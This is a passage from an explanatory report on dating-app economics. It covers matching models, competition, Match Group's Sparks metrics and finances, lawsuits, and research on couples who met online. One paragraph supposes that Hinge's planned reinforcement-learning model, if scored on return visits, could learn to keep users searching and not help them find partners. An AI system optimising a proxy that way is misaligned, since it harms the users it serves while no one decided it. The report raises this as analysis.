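| Two plans, chosen by the user | Equals only | $900 |
| One fee of $80 a round | A mix, to lengthen the search | $800 |
| One fee of $100 a round | Equals only | $700 |

Wittbrodt finds that a platform with good matching may still shut out low-ranked users altogether. In the example, the cheap plan limits the price of the expensive one, because high-ranked users can switch to the cheap plan. Without it, the platform could charge them the full $400. If three high-ranked people joined for every low-ranked one, dropping the cheap plan would raise revenue from $1,000 to $1,200.

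If the platform can also control how quickly people meet, it may slow down meetings for low types so that the cheap plan is less tempting to people who could pay for a better one. The main result depends on a "no-holdout" condition, roughly that users do not hold out for someone better than the people the platform shows them. Where that condition fails, assortative matching may no longer bring in the most revenue.

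### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement is about whether a company can charge more for a better match. In the break-even example, suppose a partner is worth $1,000 to a user. A month with a 20% chance of finding one is then worth $200, and a month with a 10% chance is worth $100. If each company charges the most that users will pay, the good matcher earns $800 per user over four months and the poor one earns $667 over 6.7 months. If both charge $20 a month, far less than the service is worth, the company that keeps users longer earns more. When the poor matcher charges $100 a month, the good one earns more only if it can charge more than about $167.

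Antler and colleagues let their platform choose its fee, but newcomers pay nothing, so the platform can't charge people for a better chance of a good first match and earns only when a match has failed. Couples in their model also end matches themselves once they learn how well they fit, which gives the platform a motive to keep the quality of fit uncertain. In Gieselmann's model an accepted match is final, so the platform has a motive to delay acceptance instead.

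The other differences seem to matter less. Private types reduced the platform's revenue in the example from $1,000 to $900 but did not make mismatches profitable. Whether utility is transferable doesn't determine the outcome either. Antler and colleagues show that their result still holds when partners bargain over the gains, and Gieselmann gets assortative matching without bargaining as long as fees are unrestricted.

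Most dating apps seem closer to the models with restricted fees. Gieselmann notes that periodic search fees are typically low and that Apple's App Store caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, while some traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that. Apps with several paid plans can sort users to some extent, as in Wittbrodt's model, but a few modestly priced plans can capture only part of what a lasting partner is worth. A recruitment agency that negotiates a large fee for each client is closer to the models without that restriction, so the same theory can imply a strong motive for delay in one business and almost none in another.

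### Competition and network effects

All three models have a single platform. A company with rivals can lose disappointed users to them. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, examine when this risk leads matchmakers to offer better technology. They find that stronger pricing power leads to worse technology when customers value the service highly.

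This is compatible with Gieselmann's finding that the freedom to charge high fees improves matching, because the two findings concern different kinds of pricing power. A company that can charge more per month, but not enough to collect the whole value of a match, loses more each time a subscriber finds a good match and leaves. A company that can collect the full value in one payment earns the same however long the subscriber stays.

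Two of the researchers explain the work for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* Strong competition keeps profit margins low, so a platform gains less from retaining each customer and more from using better matching to win customers from rivals. Competition helps less when users are patient, because they will stay with a cheaper, less effective service.

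They also recount a senior recruiting executive's complaint that the executive's firm was satisfying clients faster than its sales team could replace them. The firm responded by trying less effective matching technology. This is one unnamed firm's story, and the researchers stress that they are not accusing matchmakers of deliberately supplying poor technology.

Abeliuk and colleagues model competition between dating sites. In their model, people who want to date again are more likely to return to the same site if it served them well last time. Otherwise they join a rival and rarely come back. Match quality runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). Under one of their formulas for how often people return, a monopoly does best by offering a match of 0.5. With competition, the best choice rises to 0.75 if users who have gone to a rival have a 7% chance of coming back in each period, and to 0.9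 if they have a 1% chance.

The key assumption is that users judge the site by the quality of the match it gave them. If they blame a bad match on themselves or on dating in general, a rival puts less pressure on the company. Competition also has little effect if users see the same people and the same kind of ranking on every app.

Competition can even make things worse. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) studies online platforms for short-term remote work. These platforms mostly take a cut of workers' earnings, so they get paid when a match succeeds, but many also sell premium memberships that make workers more visible to employers. In an experiment with 465,000 employers, one platform moved premium workers to the top of search results for a random half of them. Those employers were 0.9% less likely to hire anyone.

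Haanwinckel and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole market to these results and simulated stronger competition between platforms. Competition lowered the fees on hires, which raised overall welfare when platforms didn't sell premium memberships. When they did, welfare fell, because platforms made up for the lost fees by selling more preferential treatment. Banning premium memberships raised welfare by 4.2% in the simulation. These estimates are for one kind of job market, but they suggest that competition improves matching only if platforms can't make up the lost revenue in ways that make matches worse.

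A dating app is more useful when more people are on it, so a user who leaves with a partner also takes away a possible match for other users. Wu and colleagues find that this network effect typically encourages matchmakers to hold on to users, which can make matching less precise.

In the break-even example, suppose each active user attracts another $5 a month in fees from other people. The good matcher then earns $100 per user and the poor one $167, so the reward for poor matching grows from $53 to $67. The break-even value of r stays at 1 because the extra $5 is added to every active month under both matchers. Network effects of this simple kind increase the reward for poor matching but don't change how much word of mouth it takes to remove it.

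Network effects can also protect a company from rivals, since people are reluctant to move to an empty app, but they don't always lead to a monopoly. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2018) shows that a platform offering fewer candidates can survive alongside one offering unlimited choice. When everyone sees more candidates, each user also faces more competition, and some people will pay to avoid that. People with better alternatives elsewhere prefer the unlimited platform. A specialised service could therefore compete on the quality of its matches without first becoming the biggest.

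### Predictions that could be checked

The models lead to different predictions about how a company and its users behave. Outsiders can easily check some of these, such as predictions about prices, but checking most others requires the platform's own data.

| Model | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Antler and colleagues | Apps invest in faster introductions but neglect predictions of fit; better predictions reduce repeat custom and profit | An app improves its predictions of fit and earns more per user, counting those who return |
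| Gieselmann | Users who see adverts or pay a low flat fee get more recommendations that are likely to end in rejection than similar users who pay high, tailored fees | Recommendations are equally good however users pay |
| Wittbrodt | Recommendations are well sorted even when only searching users pay; any harm takes the form of exclusion or slower service for low types | Platforms with flexible pricing still show high types people they will reject |
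| Wu and colleagues | Matching technology improves when a strong rival enters, and less so where users are patient | Matching stays the same or gets worse after a rival enters |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Users who got better matches return to the same app when they are single again | Returning users choose an app without regard to how well it matched them before |
| Haanwinckel and colleagues | Where premium memberships exist, competition increases the advantage that platforms sell | Competition reduces that advantage |

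Several of these signs have innocent explanations. An app may neglect long-term fit because nobody can predict it well, and free users may get worse recommendations because the app knows less about them. Outsiders comparing companies can't easily distinguish these explanations from a profit motive.

A randomised experiment inside one company would do better. The company could rank candidates by the best available prediction of a lasting match for a randomly chosen group of users, and keep the existing ranking for everyone else. It would then have to follow both groups for at least a year, recording how much they paid, why they left, whether they came back and how many paying users they brought with them. Those figures would give the company's own values for g, s and r. If users with the new ranking found more partners but brought in less money, the company would have a financial reason to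 keep the existing one.

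## What dating companies measure, promise and are accused of

Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and other dating services, tells investors that better matching makes it money. Its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) describe a "flywheel" in which better outcomes for users strengthen engagement and retention, which bring a larger audience and, over time, stronger finances. Some of its customers have argued in court that the company designs its apps to keep people paying rather than to find them partners. As a listed company, Match Group publishes figures every quarter, so outsiders can check part of what it tells investors.

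### Sparks and Sparks Coverage

Spencer Rascoff became chief executive of Match Group in February 2025 and took charge of Tinder that July. Umoh (2026), in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*, reports that when Rascoff asked employees what success looked like, they gave him blank stares or cited the quarterly profit targets the company had promised Wall Street. Even designers and engineers were judging their work by financial goals.

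Rascoff gave them a new measure called Sparks, based on conversations in which matched users have at least six back-and-forth exchanges. Tinder chose six because its analysis of millions of messages suggested that conversations of that length were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet. That makes Sparks a better proxy than matches, many of which lead to no conversation. But Sparks are still based only on messages, and they may not predict whether users meet or become lasting couples.

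Match Group's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) define Sparks as the number of users who have long conversations, and Sparks Coverage as the percentage of users who have at least one in a given period. If Tinder had 1,000 users and 300 of them had a long conversation, Sparks would be 300 and Sparks Coverage would be 30%. A user's first long conversation in the period therefore raises both measures, but a popular user's additional ones raise neither. The retention rankings of Kishimoto and colleagues work on a similar principle.

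The table shows how Tinder's figures changed from a year earlier. Retention here is the share of existing users still active after 30 days.

| Tinder | March 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparks | −1% | −4% |
| Sparks Coverage | +6% | +2% |
| Retention | +1% | +1% |
| Monthly active users | −7% | −7% |
| Paying users | −5% (first quarter) | −5% |
| Revenue from users, at constant exchange rates | −3% (first quarter) | −2% |

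Sparks fell even though Sparks Coverage rose, because Tinder had fewer users. With 7% fewer users and 6% higher coverage, Sparks should fall by about 1%, as it did in March. The same calculation for the second quarter gives a fall of about 5%, close to the reported 4%. Match Group attributes the weaker second-quarter comparison to product improvements that had raised the previous year's figures, and describes both measures as broadly stable since the first quarter.

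Coverage can rise without anyone having a better time on the app. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users have a Spark, and 70 of the other 700 leave. The 300 have the same conversations as before, but coverage rises from 30% to 32.3%, an increase of about 7.5%. Losing 7% of its users in this way could therefore account for the whole increase in coverage that Tinder reported in March. Retention might rise too, since the people most likely to leave would already have gone.

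Some signs point to real improvement. Match Group credits changes to its recommendations for straight women with significant gains in both measures. The fall in the number of women using Tinder also slowed, from 11% in the first quarter to 8% in the second. Tinder introduced a newer version of the algorithm in mid-July, and Sparks and Sparks Coverage had moved "substantially higher" by the end of the month, though the company gave no figures. If Tinder first tried the new ranking on a random group of users, it already knows how much of the gain came from the ranking rather than from unhappy users leaving.

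In October, Rascoff told Umoh that matches were up 14% from a year earlier and that more users were reaching the Spark threshold. In the second quarter, the share of users reaching it had risen but the number had fallen, so Rascoff may have meant the share or the period after July. Either way, matches seem to have grown much faster than long conversations. As on CoupLink, counting matches would overstate how much a new ranking helped users.

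### Whether better outcomes are bringing growth

The 2026 figures partly support the first part of the flywheel. Coverage and retention both rose. Daily use of Tinder fell by 4% in the second quarter, whereas less than a year earlier it was falling by roughly 10%. New registrations grew by 1% in March, after falling by 12% in March 2025. Match Group sees this growth as a sign that marketing and word of mouth are working.

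But Tinder was still shrinking, and retention had risen only slightly. The company also changed many things at once, including its recommendations, safety checks, social features and branding, and it spent more on marketing. The timing alone can't show that better conversations slowed the decline.

Company-wide results are even weaker. FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) gives the figures published on 2 November, which complete the table below. Changes are from a year earlier.

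| Match Group, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $864 million (+4%) | $853 million (−1%) | $891 million (−2.5%) |
| Paying users | 13.5 million (−5%) | 13.3 million (−6%) | 13.8 million (−5%) |
| Monthly revenue per paying user | $20.90 (+10%) | $21.13 (+6%) | $21.19 (+3%) |

In every quarter, the company had fewer customers than a year before, but they paid more on average. The higher payments made up for the lost customers in the first quarter but no longer did by the third. These totals include many older services besides Tinder, so they are only a rough measure of what Tinder's new algorithm achieved.

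Match Group's net profit still rose, to $174.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 from $161 million a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Match Group, Inc. Q3 Profit Climbs* (2026). But an unusual expense, a $61 million legal settlement, lowered profit in the earlier quarter. Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Releases Third Quarter Financial Results* (2025) put adjusted operating profit for that quarter at $301 million after the settlement and $2 million in restructuring charges. Without those charges, it would have been $364 million. The 2026 figure was $344.5 million, 14% above the reported $301 million but about 5% below $364 million. Higher profit in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that better matching raises profit.

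Match Group estimates that tests and product changes meant to improve users' experience cost Tinder about $8 million in revenue in the second quarter, nearly 2% of the total. It expects them to cost $30 million to $40 million over the year, down from the $60 million it originally allowed for. This suggests that the company is willing to give up some revenue to improve the app, and shows that some changes it considers good for users reduce revenue, at least at first. Match Group expects to earn the money back as more people use Tinder, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

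### Hinge's promise

Hinge fits the flywheel idea better. Its slogan is "designed to be deleted", and Match Group says the team has one objective, "helping users get out on great dates". In the second quarter of 2026, Hinge's revenue rose by 22% to $204 million and its paying users by 17% to 2.0 million.

The company expects Hinge to reach $1 billion in revenue in 2027. At its second-quarter rate, Hinge would bring in $816 million a year, so it needs to grow by about another 23%. This is compatible with the slogan, since an app can grow while its users leave happily if enough new ones arrive. But much of Hinge's growth came from entering new countries. Revenue rose by 86% in its European expansion markets, while the number of users in its established markets was roughly flat. Revenue in the established markets still grew by at least 10%, so Hinge was earning more per user there. It plans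 to increase the share of users who pay and to test another subscription tier.

Those figures don't measure how many people went on great dates. Hinge began asking some users in 2018 whether they had met, but neither set of 2026 remarks mentions that question, what Hinge does with the answers, or the number of dates. Match Group did report that nearly 9% of users in tests adopted a feature for proposing a time and an idea for a date. It also reported "improvements in dating outcomes" from Signals, a badge for users who complete their profiles, answer messages and hold meaningful conversations. It didn't define those outcomes in the first quarter, and the only one it named in the second was more conversations. If Hinge still asks people whether they met, it could publish the share who did and how many wanted to meet again, which would measure its stated objective much more closely.

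A feature called Prefilled Basics fits the slogan less well. Match Group says it saves people who return after deleting their accounts from setting everything up again.

The charitable reading is that relationships end for reasons no algorithm could have foreseen, and that making newly single people fill in the same forms again helps nobody. Match Group says the feature helps returning users have relevant experiences and succeed more quickly. People may also come back because they were happy with the app the first time.

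A sceptic would say that Hinge is making deletion less final. People who deleted the app in frustration can return more easily, and those whose relationships fail become slightly more likely to subscribe again. In Antler and colleagues' model, such repeat business gives a platform a reason not to improve its predictions of fit.

Both readings are plausible, because an honest company and a cynical one would both want to make returning easy. The feature doesn't affect whom Hinge recommends, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the matches. Hinge's records of who comes back, and when, would be better evidence. Someone who returns after ten days probably hadn't found a partner, but a four-year absence may mean a long relationship. If Hinge asked people why they had left and compared the answers with the time until they returned, it could roughly measure how long some of its matches last.

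### The accusations in court

On 14 February 2024, a group of paying users sued Match Group in federal court in San Francisco over Tinder, Hinge and The League, a more exclusive dating app. *Tinder, Hinge Lawsuit Claims Dating Apps Are Intentionally Designed to Be Addictive* (2024), on ClassAction.org, summarizes the allegations in the case, Oksayan v. Match Group.

The plaintiffs described a "perpetual pay-to-play loop". They alleged that game-like features keep people searching for rewards that the company deliberately makes elusive, while "artificial usage bottlenecks" restrict what people can do without paying. This leads people to buy subscriptions, they said, and the paid features encourage still more use. They also alleged that a secret algorithm rewards compulsive use, and that the company hid all this while promoting its apps as good ways to find a relationship. They wanted to represent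 everyone in the United States who had bought a subscription to one of the three apps in the previous four years.

Match Group called the allegations "preposterous", according to Berg's *Tinder, Hinge Seek Arb. In 'Preposterous' Addictive Apps Suit* (2024). It also argued that the plaintiffs had agreed, when they opened their accounts, to have disputes settled by a private arbitrator instead of a court. Top Class Actions' *Oksayan, et al. v. MatchGroup Inc* (2024) records that the judge sent the claims to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. The case has since ended, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025).

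The judge decided where the dispute should be heard and never ruled on whether the apps were addictive, so the public learned nothing from the case about how the algorithm works. Match Group's main factual answer was that countless users had started relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an app can produce many couples and still produce fewer than it could. Even the poor matcher in the earlier break-even example found partners for two-thirds of its users.

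The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had more success with narrower charges. Subscription Insider reports that the FTC sued Match Group in 2019, alleging that the company had lured people with fraudulent notifications and made it confusing to cancel. Another charge concerned a guarantee on Match.com. Mondaq's *FTC Swipes Left on Match Group's Deceptive Advertising and Cancellation Practices* explains that the company had promised certain subscribers a free six-month renewal if they failed to "meet someone special", but did not make the conditions clear enough.

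Match Group settled the FTC's deception suit in August 2025 for $14 million, about a day and a half of its revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025) reports that the company admitted no liability. Match must disclose the terms of the guarantee, make cancelling simple and stop retaliating against customers who dispute charges.

The settlement is relevant to retention as a measure, though not directly to how the company ranks people. A subscriber who wants to leave but can't work out how to cancel counts as a retained customer, so a company could raise its paid retention by making it hard to cancel, without changing its recommendations.

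Other lawsuits have concerned pricing and privacy. Candelore v. Tinder challenged the app's former practice of charging different prices by age. Global Dating Insights reports that the case was settled in 2025. A case filed in 2022 accused Match Group of illegally storing scans of Tinder users' faces.

### Three claims that people run together

Critics of dating apps often switch between claiming that companies deliberately make matches worse, that they design apps to prolong use, and that nobody measures how matches turn out in the long run. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

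There is little public evidence that dating companies deliberately give users worse matches than they could. The Oksayan plaintiffs alleged something close to this, but no court tested their account of the algorithm. Economic models show that a company could have a motive to do it, and one unnamed recruitment firm reportedly acted on that motive, but neither shows what a dating company did. Tinder's willingness to lose revenue on changes it expects to help users counts somewhat against the claim.

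The best evidence would be a company's records of its own ranking experiments. Suppose one version of a ranking leads to 8% more dates than another but brings in 3% less revenue. A company might choose the more profitable version once for an innocent reason, such as complaints or a technical fault. If it made the same choice in most of its tests, and its managers knew the effect on dates, the accusation would be hard to deny.

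Evidence that an app hid a user's most promising candidate would prove much less. CoupLink's researchers showed the most popular women to fewer men because those women couldn't pursue every match. Investigators would need to know why the app ranked the candidate lower and whether other users benefited.

Apps also openly sell better access. Hinge, for example, lets subscribers see only people with a Signals badge. A free user without that filter gets a worse search than a subscriber, but the company advertises this difference, which distinguishes it from secretly sabotaging matches.

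There is stronger evidence that dating companies design their apps to prolong use, partly because they say they want people to come back. Match Group reports daily use and retention to investors as signs of success. Even for Tinder Events, which helps users find local activities where they can meet, it reported that more than half of those who opened the events tab returned to it the following week. The FTC's allegations about cancellation are consistent with this, although they concern how long people pay rather than how long they search.

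It is much less clear how often the extra use harms anyone. People may come back because they are having good conversations. A company could test this by removing a feature, such as a limit on free likes or an alert about a new admirer, for a random group of users. If they spent less time and money on the app but went on as many dates as other users, the feature had mostly benefited the company. If they also went on fewer dates, it had probably helped them.

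The figures that Match Group gives investors are consistent with the claim that nobody measures users' long-run outcomes. Its measures of users' success stop at six exchanges, and its retention figures cover 30 days. But companies don't tell investors everything they measure, and at least one dating app, Tapple, uses an exit survey to ask people whether they are leaving with a partner. This claim is also the easiest of the three to disprove. A company would only have to show that it asks a sample of former users, a year or more after they leave, whether they are still with someone they met on the app.

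If no dating company has information about which couples last, the accusation of deliberate harm has to be narrower. A company without that information can't be choosing rankings because they shorten relationships, but it could still knowingly choose rankings that lead to fewer dates.

A dating company could also make lasting matches rarer by accident. Hinge is building its first reinforcement-learning model, a program that learns by trial and error which actions raise a chosen score. It is meant to predict when a user needs help and choose whether to offer a tip, a nudge or something else. Match Group doesn't say what the score is. If the score counts dates, the model should learn to send people on dates, but if it counts return visits, the model might learn to send whatever keeps people searching. The company's emails would then show no decision to keep them searching, because no one would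 have made one.

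## How couples who met online fare, and whether lasting fit can be predicted

Dating companies publish little about how long the couples they match stay together, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and marriage records. Early studies found that couples who met online did about as well as other couples, or slightly better, but later findings are more mixed. None of these studies compares one matching algorithm with another. Psychologists have separately studied whether anyone can predict which two people will suit each other, and what a better algorithm could achieve depends on the answer.

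### Couples who met before the apps

In 2013 the psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues published a survey of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. More than a third had met their spouse online. According to the University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages*, about 6% of those who met online reported a break-up, compared with 7.6% of those who met offline. Those who met online also scored slightly higher on marital satisfaction (5.64 versus 5.48).

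The dating site eHarmony commissioned the survey and paid Cacioppo as a scientific adviser. The company agreed in advance not to influence publication, and independent statisticians oversaw the work. A bigger problem is that the survey covered only people who had married, and those who went online to find a spouse may have been unusually keen on marriage. Cacioppo acknowledged that they might differ from other people in motivation or personality. Fewer than half of the online couples had met through a dating site. The rest met elsewhere online, such as on social networks or in chats and games.

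*Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet* (Rosenfeld, 2017) found no statistically significant difference in the odds of breaking up between couples who met online and other couples, after adjusting for how long they had been together and a few other differences (odds ratio 1.10). The data came from 3,009 American adults with partners, surveyed from 2009 to 2015. Before adjustment, the odds of breaking up were 2.46 times as high for couples who met online. Those couples had been together for 4.4 years on average, compared with 19.1 years for the others, and newer couples break up more often.

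Among the 1,341 couples who had met since 1995, roughly when people began meeting online, the adjusted ratio was 0.96. This corresponds to annual breakup rates of 7.0% for couples who met online and 7.3% for the others. The confidence interval was 0.66 to 1.39, so the study rules out a very large difference but not a moderate one.

Heterosexual couples who met through dating sites also married sooner. Half of those who stayed together had married within three to four years, while couples who met offline took more than ten years to reach that share. The figure for dating sites is based on only 13 marriages, but a larger set of 814 past marriages showed the same pattern. Rosenfeld could not rule out that dating sites simply attracted people who were ready to marry.

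All of these couples had met by March 2009, before Tinder existed. Rosenfeld thought it "very unlikely" that the internet had begun to harm relationships since then.

### A small gap in satisfaction

Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, surveyed 6,646 people with partners in 50 countries. They limited their comparison to relationships that began in 2010 or later, 21% of which started online. People who met offline rated their satisfaction at 4.28 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.20 for those who met online. People who met online also reported slightly lower intimacy, passion and commitment.

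The size of the gap is easy to misread. Kowal and colleagues report standardised differences of 0.35 to 0.51, which they call small to moderate. A standardised difference is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. For satisfaction they give 0.43, but the averages differ by 0.08 points, which would produce that figure only if the standard deviation were about 0.19. With whole-number answers and an average near 4.28, the standard deviation can't be below about 0.45. In the study's regressions, the gap is about 0.09, which fits the averages much better. A gap of 0.08 points is equivalent to eight people in every hundred rating their relationship one point lower.

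The question about how couples met also had only two answers, "online" and "in a traditional way", so the online group includes people who met on social media. The survey could reach only couples who were still together, which can distort the comparison. Suppose 100 online couples and 100 offline couples start out the same, with 60 in each group happy and rating their relationship 5, and 40 unhappy and rating it 3. If 30 of the unhappy offline couples split up but only 10 of the unhappy online ones do, the remaining offline couples average 4.71 and the online ones 4.33, because more of the unhappy offline couples have dropped out of the comparison.

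Kowal and colleagues recognised this problem and reweighted their data so that the two groups were similar in age, gender, social status and length of relationship. The gap remained, but groups that match on all of these can still have lost different numbers of unhappy couples to breakups.

They suggest several explanations, including too much choice, more deception and couples who have less in common. The survey didn't test these explanations, and it collected no information about respondents' partners. Findings from other recent studies are mixed on whether there is a gap. For example, *The demography of swiping right* (Potarca, 2020) found no significant difference in satisfaction among couples in Switzerland.

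### Tinder's arrival on campus

Two other studies try to get around the problem that people choose how to look for a partner. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, by Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, uses the fact that Tinder recruited its first users by promoting the app through fraternities and sororities, the student societies known together as Greek organisations. At Tufts University, a Tinder representative estimated in 2013 that 80% of Greek organisation members used the app, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

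The researchers used about 1.1 million survey responses from students at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. They compared how members and non-members at the same college changed after Tinder's full launch in the summer of 2013. If both groups would have changed in the same way without Tinder, any extra change among members is an effect of the app. The two groups followed similar trends before the launch, which supports that assumption.

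The average student had 1.5 sexual partners a year, and after the launch members had 0.22 more than they otherwise would have. Reports of sexual assault rose by 2 percentage points from 8.7%, while members' mental health improved slightly. But neither the share living with a partner nor the share reporting relationship problems changed detectably. This fits Antler and colleagues' prediction that faster search makes people try more partners before they settle.

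Comparing members with non-members would miss any benefit they shared, so Büyükeren and colleagues also compared whole colleges. At colleges with large Greek organisations, non-members became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder arrived. It is odd that the app would help non-members but not members, who used it most, and comparisons between colleges are less precise. Still, the result makes it hard to conclude that Tinder only encouraged casual sex. The survey did not follow students after college, so it can't show whether their relationships lasted.

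### Marriages and divorces by county

Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, compared the use of dating websites and apps in US counties with marriages and divorces there the following year. Their data cover websites from 2002 to 2013 and apps from 2017 to 2023, excluding the two worst pandemic years.

| A 1% increase in use of | Marriages | Divorces |
|---|---|---|
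| Dating websites | No detectable change | +0.50% |
| Dating apps | −0.40% | −0.33% |

Simply comparing counties would be misleading because a county with many single people, for instance, will have more online dating and may have a different number of marriages for the same reason. The researchers therefore use an instrument, something that changes how much people use dating services but has no other effect on marriage or divorce. Their main instrument is the use of dating services in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. When more people in those counties join an app, it becomes more useful to local people, so more of them join too.

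As a simplified example of the calculation, suppose that when use of the app in neighbouring counties rises by 10%, local use rises by 2% and local divorces rise by 1%. If use in neighbouring counties affects local divorces only through local use, then a 2% rise in local use causes a 1% rise in divorces, or 0.5% for each 1%.

This method is unreliable if use in neighbouring counties only weakly predicts local use. If local use could have risen by anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, the same 1% rise in divorces could mean that each 1% rise in use increases divorces by anywhere from 2% to 0.25%. A standard measure of the link's strength is between 2 and 3 in the main results, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found effects in the same direction when they used more distant counties, which gave a stronger link, and no effect when they replaced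 the neighbours with random counties.

They also used a test that remains reliable when instruments are weak, and it rejected the hypothesis that dating sites had no effect on divorce. But it also rejected the hypothesis that they had no effect on marriages, even though the estimate of that effect is almost exactly zero. They used several instruments at once, including the neighbouring counties' income and population, and some of these may affect local marriages directly. If a large employer closes, for example, people who commute from 40 kilometres away lose their jobs too.

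The size of the divorce effect is another reason for caution. Without the instrument, the researchers found no significant link between dating sites and divorce. They argue that noise in the usage data could have hidden one, since the data covered very few households in some counties. But the estimate with the instrument is nearly 100 times the one without it. If noise were the whole explanation, only about 1% of the variation in measured use would be real. The larger estimate also implies that doubling the use of dating sites would raise divorces by about 40%, which is hard to believe. The directions of these effects are more credible than their sizes, though even the directions are uncertain.

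If dating sites did raise divorces, the couples who had met on them may not have been the ones divorcing. The increase came mainly from use by people over 35, many of whom were already married, while use by younger people raised marriages. Ershov and colleagues suggest that dating sites made it easier for unhappy spouses to find someone else. (Whether such a divorce is a bad outcome depends on the marriage it ends.)

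They suggest that apps reduced marriages because swiping is so easy that people keep looking. Fewer marriages eventually lead to fewer divorces, but this can explain only a little of a drop in divorces within a year or so, because most marriages that end in divorce last longer than that. Greater use of apps aimed at LGBTQ+ people was associated with slightly more marriages, perhaps because those users previously had the fewest ways to meet partners.

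### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Period | What it counted | Result for online dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo and colleagues | Married 2005–2012 | Break-ups and satisfaction among people who married | Slightly better |
| Rosenfeld | Met 1995–2009 | Break-ups; time to marriage | No clear difference in break-ups; faster marriage |
| Kowal and colleagues | Together since 2010 or later | Satisfaction and love among couples still together | Slightly worse |
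| Büyükeren and colleagues | Students, 2008–2019 | Sexual partners, living together, relationship problems | More partners; no clear change in relationship problems |
| Ershov and colleagues, websites | 2002–2013 | All marriages and divorces in a county | More divorces |
| Ershov and colleagues, apps | 2017–2023 | All marriages and divorces in a county | Fewer marriages and divorces |

Some of these results are compatible. A dating site could produce slightly better marriages among people who met on it and also lead other people to leave marriages they already had. Cacioppo's survey would show the first effect, and the county records would show the second.

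The shift from favourable to less favourable findings about couples who met online could come from changes in the services or in who uses them. Suppose that 80% of couples who want to settle down stay together for five years, compared with 50% of other couples, regardless of where they met. If 40% of offline couples want to settle down, 62% of all offline couples will last. An early dating website where 70% of couples want to settle down will look better, because 71% of its couples will last. If online dating then becomes popular with people who want something casual, and only 30% of its couples want to settle down, the figure falls to 59% and online dating looks worse than meeting offline.

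The mix of users changed as online dating moved from websites to apps. In Ershov and colleagues' data, people aged 25 to 29 made up 7% of website users and 27% of app users. The services also changed, from long questionnaires to photos and swiping, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effects of the design from those of who used the services.

The date when a couple met or married also matters because newer couples have had less time to separate. Someone who married in 2012 and answered a survey the same year, for example, had hardly had time to divorce. Rosenfeld's unadjusted result shows how much comparisons can mislead when they ignore differences in the length of relationships.

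Evidence is mixed on whether couples who met online have less in common. Ershov and colleagues find that greater use of dating apps raised the share of couples of the same race, but that dating websites reduced the share with the same level of education.

### What these comparisons leave out

Even a perfect comparison between couples who met online and couples who met offline would not show whether dating apps rank people well. A new ranking changes only whom the app shows first, while meeting online also changes how many candidates people see, what they know about them and whether they have friends in common.

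Comparing couples who met on an app with couples who met offline doesn't show how well the app ranks potential partners. If 70% of offline couples and 66% of app couples stayed together for five years, a different ranking on the same app might raise the app's figure to 74% or lower it to 60%, and the four-point gap wouldn't indicate which. Even if app couples did better than offline couples, the ranking could still be poor, because the app's larger choice of partners might make up for it.

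Studies of couples also leave out everyone who never found a partner. Suppose that under one ranking, 30 of every 100 users enter a relationship and 20 of them are still in it five years later. Under another, 20 enter a relationship and 16 are still in it. A larger share of couples stay together under the second ranking (80% against 67%), but a person joining the app has a better chance of a lasting relationship under the first (20% against 16%). A company that advertised the share of its couples who stayed together could raise that figure by introducing only the pairs most likely to last.

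### Being liked and being a good fit

Early dating sites promised compatible partners as well as a large choice of them. eHarmony used a 258-question questionnaire and advertised its algorithm as proven to predict the success of long-term relationships. To assess such promises, psychologists separate how much people like each other in general from how well two particular people fit.

Suppose Ines and Ruth each meet Omar and Paul, and rate how much they would like to see them again.

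| | Omar | Paul | Average rating given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Ruth | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average rating received | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Each rating has four parts:

*rating = overall average + how keen the rater is in general + how popular the other person is + fit*

The overall average rating is 5. Ruth gives ratings 1 point below average and Paul receives ratings 1.5 points below average, so her expected rating of him is 2.5. She gives him 3, so their fit is +0.5. The same calculation gives +0.5 for Ines and Omar, and −0.5 for each of the other two pairs. Ruth still prefers Omar, but she likes Paul more than her and Paul's averages would suggest.

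An app that predicts popularity will show Omar to both women. This may produce more likes, but only one of them can have him as a partner. If everyone ends up with one partner, each person's keenness and popularity count once regardless of the pairing, so only fit can change the total. Pairing Ines with Omar and Ruth with Paul gives 8 + 3 = 11, while the other pairing gives 4 + 5 = 9, and the difference of 2 comes entirely from fit.

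This holds when the parts are added together. In Gieselmann's model, where the partners' ranks are multiplied, sorting people by rank also raises the total. But the example shows why a company can be very good at predicting likes and still be unable to make its users as a group much happier with their partners.

### Predicting attraction before people meet

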